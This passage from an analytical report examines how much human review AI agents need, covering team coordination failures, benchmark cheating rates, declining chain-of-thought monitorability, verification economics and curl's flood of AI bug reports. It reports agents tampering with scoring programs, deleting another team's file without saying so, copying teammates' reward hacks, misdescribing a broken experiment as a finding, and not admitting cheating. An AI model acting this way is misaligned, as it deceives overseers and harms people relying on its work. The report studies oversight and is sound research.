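Most pairs never interact, however. An agent that books travel may never need to communicate with one that reconciles invoices. A company can also restrict which agents communicate. If it divides 100 agents into ten teams of ten and lets only the team leaders communicate across teams, there are 45 pairs inside each team and 45 pairs of leaders. The total is 495 pairs, a tenth of the 4,950 possible without teams.

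Counting only the agents that exchange messages can also miss interactions, because agents running on the same model may react to the same information in the same way. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested nine agents that each had a job to finish. One resource had room for six jobs and another for two. With one model, after the agents saw a record of an earlier success, all nine chose the larger resource in all 24 trials, so six jobs got done when eight could have been. In a traffic experiment, *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) found that a shared warning about other drivers led agents to make the same poor choice without communicating. In one mixed group, people's journeys averaged 44 minutes and the agents' averaged 80.

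Someone reviewing just one of these agents might find its choice reasonable. To catch the problem, a supervisor has to look at what the whole group did, which adds one thing to monitor rather than 4,950.

### When a team does worse than one agent

Dividing a task among agents can change the result even when they all have the same model and goal. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single programming agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers for each of five Claude models, running most set-ups about 30 times.

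In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the program could treat only 14 of the 100 patients in the test set without exceeding the limit. Since 28 of them had sepsis, staying within the limit would have meant missing at least half the cases, and the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

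The team's program caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's program did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, about 35 points with the next two models, and five points or less with the two weakest. But when the task was to build a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on a different task.

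Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each group member leaves a problem to the others. The programmers tended to finish their own parts without testing the whole program on patient data, and when they did notice harm, they were less likely to fix it. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but much less of the gap in the recommender task.

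Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to put one programmer in charge of the whole system's safety, with the power to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. A deployer can do both in a one-time setup. The study covers only Claude models and tasks that force a choice, and it assumes that the single agent chooses correctly. Someone who cared more about cost might prefer the team's program, but would still want to know that dividing the work had changed the priorities.

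Agents that work for different people don't start with a shared goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five models in 77 scenarios across four settings: a shared computing budget, a queue for merging software changes, a clinic's calendar, and group orders or bookings. Each scenario compared one agent serving everyone with a team in which each user had their own agent. The teams usually did worse. With the shared computing budget, teams running Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the single agent. Larger teams also left more of the work undone. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16.

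Letting agents communicate more did not always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents that could message one another booked 69.5% of urgent patients and rebooked the people those patients displaced, but agents that could not send messages managed 81%. In the group orders, one user asked for something specific, such as only a side dish. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent often ordered without reading it.

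Paliskara and colleagues fixed much of this by blocking an order until the agent had read its messages. When they reran orders in which Opus 5 teams had ignored the request, 73% succeeded with the block, compared with 46% without it. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. Neither remedy required a person to approve each order or appointment, but the remedies differed between settings, so a deployer would need to find out which problem it had.

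Such fixes depend on someone being responsible for the system the agents share. A clinic can change the rules of its own calendar. But when four friends' agents share a restaurant order, each friend can instruct only their own agent, and only the company that runs the ordering service can make all four agents wait.

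## Do better models need less checking?

In the formula for oversight burden, a better model could reduce r, the share of actions that need review, and t, the time each review takes. There is good evidence that r has fallen for some kinds of work. There is less evidence on t, and it is mixed.

### How fewer errors reduce review

Suppose a company's agents complete 1,000 tasks a day, and the company can accept 20 faulty ones going undetected. A model that gets 4% wrong produces 40 faulty tasks, so reviewers have to catch 20. If they pick tasks at random and catch 90% of the faulty ones they review, they need to review 556 tasks a day. A better model that gets 2.5% wrong produces 25 faulty tasks, so reviewers have to catch only five, which takes 222 reviews. A 37.5% drop in the error rate therefore cuts the number of reviews by 60%.

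In general, let e be the error rate, m the share of tasks that the company can accept as undetected failures, and c the share of faults that reviewers notice. As long as e is larger than m, the company needs a review share of

**r = (1 − m/e) / c**

Once the error rate falls to the accepted level, the company can meet its target without reviewing tasks. A modest improvement in the model can therefore save a lot of work when the error rate is close to that level.

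By the same arithmetic, review work grows faster than use. If the company doubles its tasks to 2,000 a day and still accepts only 20 failures, the better model produces 50 faulty tasks and reviewers must catch 30 of them. That takes 1,333 reviews, six times as many as before the doubling and more than twice as many as the old model needed.

### Do more capable models cheat less?

An agent sometimes completes a task by cheating, for example by tampering with the program that scores it. A reviewer can easily overlook this because the work looks finished. Gray Swan, a security startup, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to report how often agents running on 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one example, an agent had to free up space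 in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Newer models often cheated less than older ones from the same developer. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. The Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

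Capability explains these differences poorly, though. Claude Fable 5.2 scores about twice as high as Opus 5.5 on the Remote Labor Index, but the two have the same cheating rate. The developer seems to matter more, since the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. The estimates are imprecise (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so the order of the models that cheated least could be partly chance, but the gap between them and the models that cheated most is too large to be explained by chance.

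Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found no clear link between capability and cheating in its own cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* attributes much of the variation to how developers train their models. A Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告：GPT、Claude五款模型集体作弊* (茄子, 2026), gives cheating rates for three successive OpenAI models: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With 475 runs per model, differences this small could easily be due to chance, so the two upgrades gave reviewers no clear reason to check less for cheating.

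The wording of a task can matter more than a model upgrade. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode, gave 22 models the same 23 hacking exercises with three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more when told not to.

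The study also shows how misleading a success rate can be. Without the warnings, models appeared to pass 41.5% of the exercises but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Earlier audits of the same benchmark found far less cheating. One, by the US standards agency NIST, found it in 0.3% of runs. The audits covered different models and runs, so they don't contradict each other, and NIST acknowledges that its review tool could miss cases. But a company that wants to review less because its agents rarely cheat first has to check carefully how often they do.

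### Older and newer models on the same work

Cheating is only one kind of failure, and newer models make fewer mistakes overall on many tests. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well an agent operates a computer, OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which reduces the shortfall from a perfect score by a fifth. Astra also took about 40 minutes per task instead of 75, so someone watching it throughout would save almost half the time. Anthropic's staff also intervened less often per session as Claude improved.

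Epoch AI's tests on its own work are closer to what an employer would want to know. Graders mark each result against the requirements an employee's work would have to meet, and only a score of 100% means Epoch could hand over the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. In November, Hong (2026) tested six models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the staff standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

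If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's upgrade roughly halved the share of requirements its model missed, while OpenAI's upgrade left that share unchanged. Yet OpenAI's model had improved on benchmarks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 on Epoch's capability index, and its successor roughly tied with Fable 5.2, which scored 174. A company that switched models because of the index might have found its staff had just as much to correct.

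People also can't skip 82% of the checking just because the average is 82%. Hong and colleagues note that a person still has to find and fix each mistake, and some mistakes take expertise to find. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models, it set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Someone who read only the conclusions would have learned something false, and would have had to look at the set-up to discover why.

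For work like this, r stays at 100% until the model is good enough, and then it can drop quickly. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Before a model is good enough, improvements can still save repair time, but no one can skip the review.

### Wrong answers that look like right ones

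How much checking a model needs also depends on whether it says when it can't answer a question. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they can't answer a factual question correctly. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

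A model that knows more can therefore leave more errors to find. Suppose one model knows the answers to 800 of 1,000 questions and guesses on 59% of the rest. It gives 118 wrong answers, mixed in with 800 right ones. Another model knows only 600 answers but guesses on 11% of the rest, so it gives 44 wrong answers and declines 356 questions, leaving them for a person. The weaker model leaves more work undone, but a larger share of its answers can be used without checking.

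Models rank differently on cheating and guessing. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests but a high guessing rate, while the Gemini 4 models cheat more and guess less. The model that saves the most review might therefore differ between an office that answers factual enquiries and one that lets agents change shared files.

### Why each review may take longer

One quick way to check an agent is to read the reasoning it writes as it works. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied how OpenAI's training methods affect how useful this reasoning is to a monitor. They found that improving a model's initial training also improves its ability to reason without writing anything down. They acknowledge that their measures are only proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but they expect written reasoning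 to become a less useful guide as models become more intelligent.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports, based on tests, that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. In the technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. Neither study timed human reviewers, so we don't know how many minutes this adds to t. But a reviewer who can't rely on an agent's written reasoning has to work out what happened from its actions and results, which is presumably slower.

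Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. In AISI's cheating study, models didn't consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. For every capability evaluation AISI publishes, its staff read the transcripts to make sure that cheating has not inflated the results. AISI warns that this work delays results and could become impractical if developers release models faster.

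Longer outputs also take longer to check. Suppose an agent used to draft single contract clauses and can now draft a contract of 40 clauses. If a lawyer takes three minutes to check each clause, reading the contract takes two hours, the same as reading 40 separate clauses. But the lawyer also has to make sure that a definition in clause 2 fits a payment rule in clause 31, which nobody had to do when the clauses belonged to different contracts. This adds to the total checking time, which rises further if the firm now orders more contracts.

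Better writing could offset some of this. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that testers found Fable 5.2 clearer than earlier models in its line. If an agent lists its assumptions and marks the clauses it was unsure about, the lawyer knows where to start checking. But a clear summary can also make mistaken work more convincing, as with the experiment whose faulty set-up was presented as a discovery.

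### Why rare errors are hard to catch

A reviewer who reads 50 tasks a day from a model that gets 4% wrong sees about two errors a day. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, the reviewer sees about one a month. Staying alert through hundreds of correct results is hard, and a reviewer who rarely sees an error gets little practice at recognising one. The remaining errors may also be subtler because the model no longer makes the obvious ones.

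This weakens the benefit of a better model but usually wouldn't cancel it. In the example with 1,000 tasks a day, reviewers noticed 90% of the faults they saw. That share would have to drop to 36% before the model with the 2.5% error rate needed as many reviews as the old one. But where even one failure is too many, reviewers have to look at everything, and any drop in the share of faults they notice lets more harm through.

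It also takes more work to measure how good a model is when errors are rare. A reviewer checking tasks at random needs about 250 tasks to find ten errors at an error rate of 4%, and about 10,000 at 0.1%, even if they catch every error. A company that has found no errors in 200 reviews might be using an excellent model, but a model that gets 1% of tasks wrong would also show no errors in 200 reviews about one time in seven.

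### When better models get weightier tasks

People usually give a better model different work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says customers can delegate tasks to the model with more confidence and trust its judgment. Mowshowitz thinks Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes and recommends saving Fable for difficult, complex or long tasks. If people follow that advice, they will give the strongest model the work in which mistakes are hardest to find and often do the most harm.

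AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) states that an agent's mistakes can do more damage when it has more access or works in a higher-stakes setting. Suppose an older model sorts customer enquiries and gets 2% wrong, and each mistake costs $10. The expected loss is 20 cents per task, which the company accepts without review. A better model then takes over refunds and gets only 0.5% wrong, but each mistake costs $200, so the expected loss is $1 per task. To bring it back to 20 cents, reviewers have to catch 80% of the mistakes. If they notice 90% of the mistakes in the refunds they review, they must review about 89% of all refunds.

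The error rate fell by three quarters, but the company went from reviewing nothing to reviewing almost everything. The company chose this, since it could have kept the better model on enquiries. A fair test of whether better models need less checking would keep the task the same, as the OSWorld comparison does.

### Work that a computer can check

When a computer can check work conclusively, checking can remain easy however capable the model is. The clearest case is a formal proof in a language such as Lean, where every step is written in a form that a program can verify. The program accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from something already proved. An invalid step fails whether a student, an expert or an AI model wrote the proof, even if the model tried to cheat.

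A longer proof takes the computer more time to check, but a person needs to read only the theorem's statement, the definitions it uses and the list of assumptions. If a better model writes a 100,000-line proof of a much harder theorem instead of a 1,000-line proof, human review may barely increase. In the formula, the number of actions would then rise a hundredfold and the average human review time per action would fall by almost the same factor.

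People still have to check that the statement means what they intended. Suppose a bank wants a proof that a program sorts payments by date, and writes the requirement as "the output is always in date order". A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. The bank also has to require that the output contains exactly the same payments as the input. The proof checker can't detect the omission, because the proof of the incomplete requirement is correct.

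Ordinary software tests give much weaker protection because they try only some of the possible inputs. A program can pass by storing the expected answers to those tests without solving the problem. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents on six models. When agents learned that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round. After agents saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

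Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it cheated too. A company that relies on automated tests would therefore do well to keep some tests hidden and remove rejected work from the records its agents share. Someone has to maintain both measures, whereas a proof checker needs no hidden tests.

Most office work falls between these cases. A program can confirm that the invoices in a ledger add up to the bank payments, but not that each payment went to the right supplier. A company can automate the arithmetic and leave people to check the suppliers, which reduces t without a better model.

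### Where better models could keep the burden level

The world's capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold in a year. If use grew that fast, average review time per action would have to fall by 78% a year to keep total review time constant.

Formal proofs could meet that condition for years, as long as most of the growth comes from longer proofs and not from more theorems for people to read. Routine work could meet it for a while if the standard is clear and mistakes do little harm. Suppose a designer spends ten minutes checking and correcting each chart from an agent, and a better model cuts this to one minute. That tenfold saving would offset about a year and a half of growth at 4.6-fold a year. After that, the designer would have to let some charts through without looking at them.

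Open-ended work is much less likely to break even. If a researcher needs an hour to read an agent's plan and two hours to correct it, a model that halves the corrections reduces the total from three hours to two. That saves a third of the time, but breaking even requires saving more than three quarters. Even a model whose plans needed no corrections would save only two thirds, unless the researcher stopped reading them.

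## What happens when AI output outgrows the people who check it?

When AI produces more work than people can check, an organisation can delay the work, hire more reviewers or use it unchecked. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect competition to push many firms towards using unchecked work, and they use an economic model to explain why this can be profitable.

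### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

Each task in the model has two costs. The *cost to automate* is the cost of having AI do the task, and it falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The *cost to verify* is the cost of having a person establish whether the result is right:

**cost to verify = w × d / S**

Here w is the reviewer's wage, d is the delay before a mistake would show, and S is the reviewer's experience. A programming error may show within milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years. Catalini and colleagues argue that a long delay makes checking expensive even if the output is quick to read, because the reviewer remains responsible for an outcome nobody can see yet. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee the outcome.

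A firm automates a task if AI costs less than a person, and it can afford to check the result if checking costs less than it has budgeted. Tasks that meet both conditions are in the "safe industrial zone". In the "runaway risk zone", AI costs less than a person but the firm can't afford to check its output. In the "human artisan zone", the firm can afford checking but AI is too expensive, and in the "pure tacit zone" both are too expensive.

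Suppose a firm would pay a person $100 to do any of the five tasks below and would spend at most $30 to check each one. With w at $100 and S at 10, checking costs $10 for each day of delay.

| Task | Cost to automate | Days until a mistake shows | Cost to verify | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconcile a batch of invoices | $2 | 0.5 | $5 | Safe industrial |
| Answer a complaint | $5 | 2 | $20 | Safe industrial |
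| Choose a supplier for a long contract | $20 | 300 | $3,000 | Runaway risk |
| Repair the office printer | $400 | 0.1 | $1 | Human artisan |
| Choose a new head of sales | $600 | 500 | $5,000 | Pure tacit |

AI can do three of the five tasks cheaply enough, so *agent measurability* is 60%. People can affordably check three, so *human measurability* is also 60%. The *measurability gap* is the first figure minus the second, which is zero here. The firm still has a task in the risk zone, the supplier contract, which AI can do but people can't affordably check. The gap is zero because the printer task, which people can easily check but AI can't do cheaply enough, offsets the contract. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the gap can mislead in this way. They also define the *verifiable share* as the percentage of tasks that AI can do cheaply enough and people can affordably check, which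 is 40% here. Subtracting it from agent measurability gives the share in the risk zone, 20%.

Now suppose all automation costs fall to a tenth. A robot can repair the printer for $40 and AI can choose the head of sales for $60, so agent measurability rises to 100%. Human measurability stays at 60%, and two of the five tasks are now in the risk zone, although nobody has become worse at checking. If the reviewers' experience then halved, checking a complaint would cost $40 and a third task would enter the risk zone.

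### Why unchecked work can pay

The firm in the example saves $80 by letting AI choose the supplier. Suppose an unchecked AI choice, compared with a person's, adds a 1% chance of a $20,000 loss, which costs $200 on average. If the firm bears the whole loss, it is better off paying a person to choose. But if nine tenths of the loss falls on its customers and lenders, the firm expects to lose only $20 and comes out $60 ahead, while everyone together is $120 worse off. Checking the AI's choice wouldn't help, because it costs $3,000.

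Catalini and colleagues call such hidden harm a "Trojan Horse" externality. The AI's work looks good on every available measure but isn't what people wanted. One of their examples is a tutoring program that keeps students satisfied by giving them the answers. In their model, the total harm depends on the amount of AI work, the share of it that nobody verifies, and how far the AI has drifted from what people intend.

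Firms also have a reason to let others develop better checks. A firm that builds a good checking tool, or discovers a new kind of failure, pays the full cost, but other firms can learn from its work. The model therefore predicts that firms will check too little wherever they bear only part of the losses. Narayanan and Kapoor's reliance on self-interest is also weakest in those cases.

### Where experienced reviewers come from

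Catalini and colleagues use the term "missing junior loop" for the problem of the city whose accounting firms stopped hiring trainees: if AI does the junior work, fewer people become able to check it. In their simplified version, experience settles at

**S = (routine work + practice) / rate of loss**

Suppose people spend half their time on routine work, do no separate practice, and lose 10% of their experience a year. Their experience then settles at 0.5/0.1, or 5. If AI takes over four fifths of the routine work, their experience falls slowly toward 1, reaching about 3.4 after five years and 2.5 after ten. To prevent the decline, they would have to spend 40% of their time on practice that produces nothing to sell.

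Some evidence supports the first part of this argument. Catalini and colleagues cite research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to replace work rather than assist with it. Catalini and colleagues also cite Beane's research on robotic surgery, in which trainees had to find unofficial ways to learn because automation had disrupted their training. But neither finding shows that people later became worse at checking AI.

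Catalini and colleagues also consider that experts' pay may rise faster than their speed. A reviewer who works twice as fast but charges three times as much adds 50% to the cost of each check. By the same formula, a less experienced workforce would make checking cheaper, which is the opposite of what the missing junior loop implies. Whether losing experts makes checking more expensive therefore depends on how wages respond, which the model doesn't determine.

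### Does checking have to stay expensive?

Catalini and colleagues' model shows that unchecked work grows if automation gets cheaper and checking doesn't. They did not calibrate the model to data, so it doesn't show how fast this is happening. *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, a summary by Murray published by the MIT Sloan School of Management, mentions that AI's score on a software benchmark rose from 4.4% to 71.7% in a year. That is evidence about what AI can produce, not about whether checking became more expensive.

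The claim that human checking is the bottleneck is also partly true by definition. In the model, an automated check, such as a software test, counts as execution rather than verification. Verification is then whatever checking people still have to do, so no success in automating checks could refute the claim. It is more useful to ask how much checking is left for people. Besides mathematical proofs, Catalini and colleagues give protein structures as an example of results that are much easier to check than to produce.

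Better tools can also reveal mistakes sooner. If software could expose a bad supplier in two days instead of 300, verifying the choice would cost $20 instead of $3,000, and the task would be safe even without more experienced reviewers. Such a tool might catch late deliveries, which show up in records, but probably not a supplier that will go bankrupt in three years.

The cheapest alternative to human checking is to have AI check AI. Catalini and colleagues think this creates false confidence because the two systems may have the same blind spots. Suppose an agent produces 100 faulty results and an AI checker catches 90% of the faults it can recognise. Ten get through if it can recognise them all, but 46 get through if 40 of the faults come from a shared blind spot. If a second copy of the checker caught 90% of the recognisable faults the first missed, it would reduce the ten to one, but the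 46 only to about 41, because it has the same blind spot.

This is a strong argument against counting AI checks as independent, but not against using them, since even the flawed checker removed more than half of the faults. Catalini and colleagues assume in their model that AI checking makes systems drift from human intentions much faster, but they do not measure this effect. Reid and colleagues also worry about correlated errors, and add that an AI judge may be too agreeable towards the system it evaluates. How much this matters will depend on the systems and the task, and a firm can find out only by comparing the AI's verdicts with a more reliable check.

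### What reviewing does to reviewers

Human reviewers have blind spots, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that overseeing AI makes those blind spots worse. It reviews research on several ways this can happen. One is *automation bias*, in which people accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. People are also more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own view. A third is *approval fatigue*, in which people pay less attention to repeated permission requests, a problem Anthropic has conceded.

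People may also lose the skills they need to notice mistakes. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation, because the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator has had when it fails. A newer study in the review, by Dhanorkar and colleagues, found that experienced developers who oversee coding agents took shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, or assuming that code was correct because it passed its tests.

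The evidence is uneven. Much of it comes from older kinds of automation, and some of it only indirectly concerns review. For example, an early study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but brain connectivity doesn't measure how well they would catch an agent's errors. People may also adapt, as they did to search engines. According to the paper, however, a search engine returns documents for people to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise steps in a plan already under way. That is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder. Still, experienced Claude Code users interrupt at a higher rate, which suggests that people do change how they supervise.

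The paper argues that better explanations from the agent may not solve the problem, because people rarely study them closely. It also warns of a feedback loop. If developers train a model to treat approvals as success, and tired reviewers approve whatever is easy to skim, the training may reward confident summaries that discourage scrutiny. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't show that it has happened.

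Reid and colleagues call it *oversight saturation* when agents act faster, and in greater numbers, than their overseers can follow. Suppose a reviewer receives 60 requests in an eight-hour day, which allows eight minutes for each, and approves 58. A year later the reviewer receives 480 requests a day, has one minute for each, and approves 470. The approval rate has barely changed, but the reviewer may now be checking almost nothing. Reid and colleagues warn that saturation can set in unnoticed long before a specific failure gets through.

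A drop in rejections is just as ambiguous, since it could mean that the agents have improved or that the reviewer is more tired. The formula for the cost to verify leaves out fatigue and treats the reviewer's last decision of the day as equal to the first. If tired reviewers miss more, the real cost of a reliable check rises with volume, and Catalini and colleagues' model may overstate what human checking can do.

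### More code from newcomers, more review for experts

Software is well suited to studying these effects because open-source projects keep public records of who wrote and reviewed each change. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) examined projects before and after GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, became available. It compared projects in languages that Copilot officially supported with projects in other languages to separate the tool's effect from general trends.

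In the supported languages, lines added rose by 17.7%, but pull requests (proposed changes that someone has to approve) rose by only 4.3%. That implies about 13% more lines per request. For a given number of requests, developers also did 2.4% more rework, which the study attributes to AI-assisted contributions that fit a project's standards less well. Experienced developers reviewed more code and wrote less of their own.

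So a project's total output can rise while its most experienced members produce less, because other people's AI use creates work for them. The extra rework was small, though, and the study covered an early version of Copilot. Today's agents can write whole changes, so each person can create far more review work, but the code may also need less correction. We can't tell from the study which effect is larger now.

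### When bug reports got better

curl is an open-source program for transferring data, and its developers estimate that there are about 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. Anyone can report a suspected security flaw, and a small team has to decide whether it is real. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer, has described how AI changed this work. His posts are one person's account and contain no detailed time records, but they follow the same team doing the same job while AI improved.

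At first the problem was bad reports. Stenberg writes that more than 15% of reports used to describe real vulnerabilities, but the share fell below 5% in 2025 as people submitted flaws that AI had invented. At the end of January 2026 the project stopped paying for reports, in the hope of removing the incentive to submit bad ones.

Reports to the project dropped at first, but from March they were more numerous and better than before, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). By late May they were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate and twice the 2025 rate, and Stenberg was spending almost all his days on them (*The pressure*, 2026). Halfway through its release cycle, the project already had a record 12 confirmed vulnerabilities.

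Better reports therefore increased the work. In his slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg writes that assessing a report takes hours to days, and that higher-quality reports take longer. Fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick, but someone first has to understand the problem and decide whether it is a security vulnerability or an ordinary bug, a distinction AI still often gets wrong.

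An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a team receives 100 reports in a month, rejects 80 of them after an hour each, and spends eight hours on each of the other 20. That takes 240 hours. If the number of reports doubles and the team can reject only 40 of them after an hour, the other 160 take eight hours each. The total is then 1,320 hours, five and a half times as long.

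The team still had to spend time checking findings that AI had marked as confirmed. In May, someone with access to Anthropic's Mythos model used it to scan curl and sent the team five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the team concluded that one was a minor vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms, Stenberg reports. Two other AI tools had earlier flagged 809 possible problems, of which the team confirmed about 15%, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 17 October 2025. People therefore examined nearly 700 items without finding anything to fix, along with roughly 120 real problems.

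Security reports also kept Stenberg from reviewing proposed code changes, and he apologised for the backlog in a weekly email in June. By October, about ten new reports were arriving each day, and more contributors were submitting code written partly by AI. Stenberg suspected that some of them didn't understand what their agents had produced. The project limited each contributor to two open pull requests, as he explained in his email of 24 October 2026.

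Two days later the project made all reports of low or medium severity public so that outsiders could help assess them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, attributes the change entirely to the "avalanche" of reports and describes all the key maintainers as overloaded. Over 90% of reports in recent years had been below high severity, so the change opened most of the work to volunteers. But anyone can now also read about a minor flaw before the team fixes it.

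On 5 November a single automated email from Anthropic's scanning service gave people on the curl project 68 items to assess: 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. Anthropic rated 44 of the vulnerabilities as low severity and one as medium. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, notes that the project had asked for the scan, and that other people with AI tools would probably have found the same flaws. Each finding included instructions for reproducing it, and many included a suggested fix, which should shorten the work.

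Someone can run an AI scan in a few minutes and create hours of work for curl's team, much as a firm in Catalini and colleagues' model can save money at others' expense. But a valid report also leads to a fix that benefits everyone who uses curl. The team kept assessing reports instead of letting work through unchecked, as the model predicts it would. To do this, its members worked long hours and delayed other work. Stenberg explains this partly by pride in the work and partly by contracts with customers who pay for secure software, and a firm with neither might have behaved differently.

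Wider use and better models both contributed to the sharp increase in reports. Several people often report the same flaw because they use the same tools, and those tools now find flaws that earlier ones missed. However, curl may not be typical. In a comparison covering roughly 2025, the reporting platform HackerOne found that reports to curl rose sharply, while reports to similar projects such as Ruby, Node and Rails stayed flat or declined slightly.

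Stenberg's experience also bears on whether AI can check AI. He finds human code review much better overall, but AI reviewers often find another problem or two in complicated changes after people can find no more. People and AI evidently miss different things, so using both catches more than using either alone. His experience doesn't test the worst case in Catalini and colleagues' argument, in which a model reviews code written by a copy of itself.

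### What companies say about human review

Surveys are broader but much less detailed. VentureBeat, a technology news site, asks people at companies whether they let AI agents change software or systems in live use based on automated tests alone. In August 2026, 56% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said they already allowed this for certain changes or were building systems to allow it within a year. The July figure was 75% (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*).

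The 56% consists of 32% who already allowed such changes and 24% who were working towards allowing them. Another 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July. If these answers reflect a real change, some firms are responding to the shortage of checking by keeping human approval rather than giving it up, as Catalini and colleagues predict they will. But nearly a third had already given it up for at least some changes.

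The sample is a weak basis for either conclusion. The August survey had 140 respondents, but 16% worked at organisations without autonomous agents, so the main figure is based on fewer than 120 people. They were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. July's respondents were a separate group, and fewer of them made the final decision on buying AI, but the share also fell among those decision-makers, from 88% to 61%.

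Part of the fall from 75% to 56% may be due to the two surveys reaching different kinds of company. The share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, and companies rarely adopt software that quickly.

VentureBeat also found that 61% of respondents whose organisations test AI before release had seen at least one case in the past year in which an agent or AI feature passed internal tests and then failed in front of customers. Passing a test therefore doesn't guarantee that a feature will work in use. But the 61% isn't a failure rate, because a company with one failure in 10,000 releases counts the same as a company with one in ten. It also doesn't show that human reviewers would have caught the failures.

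When respondents were asked which single investment in reliability would grow most over the next year, 30% chose human review and 26% chose tools for monitoring live systems, a difference that could be due to chance. These answers don't measure how much anyone will spend, and even spending figures wouldn't show how well reviewers work. A company could truthfully report that a person approves every change even if that person has one minute for each and rejects almost none.

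## Do recorded harms follow the amount of use or the capability of the model?

Mistakes that reviewers miss may later lead to a wrong payment, a crash or a break-in. Records of these harms could help show whether the amount of use or the capability of the model drives them, because we would expect a different pattern in each case.

### Two predictions

If harm follows use, incidents should rise steadily as people use AI more, and each model's share of incidents should be close to its share of use. Most incidents would involve ordinary models. If harm follows capability, incidents should jump after developers release stronger models, and those models should account for a larger share of incidents than of use.

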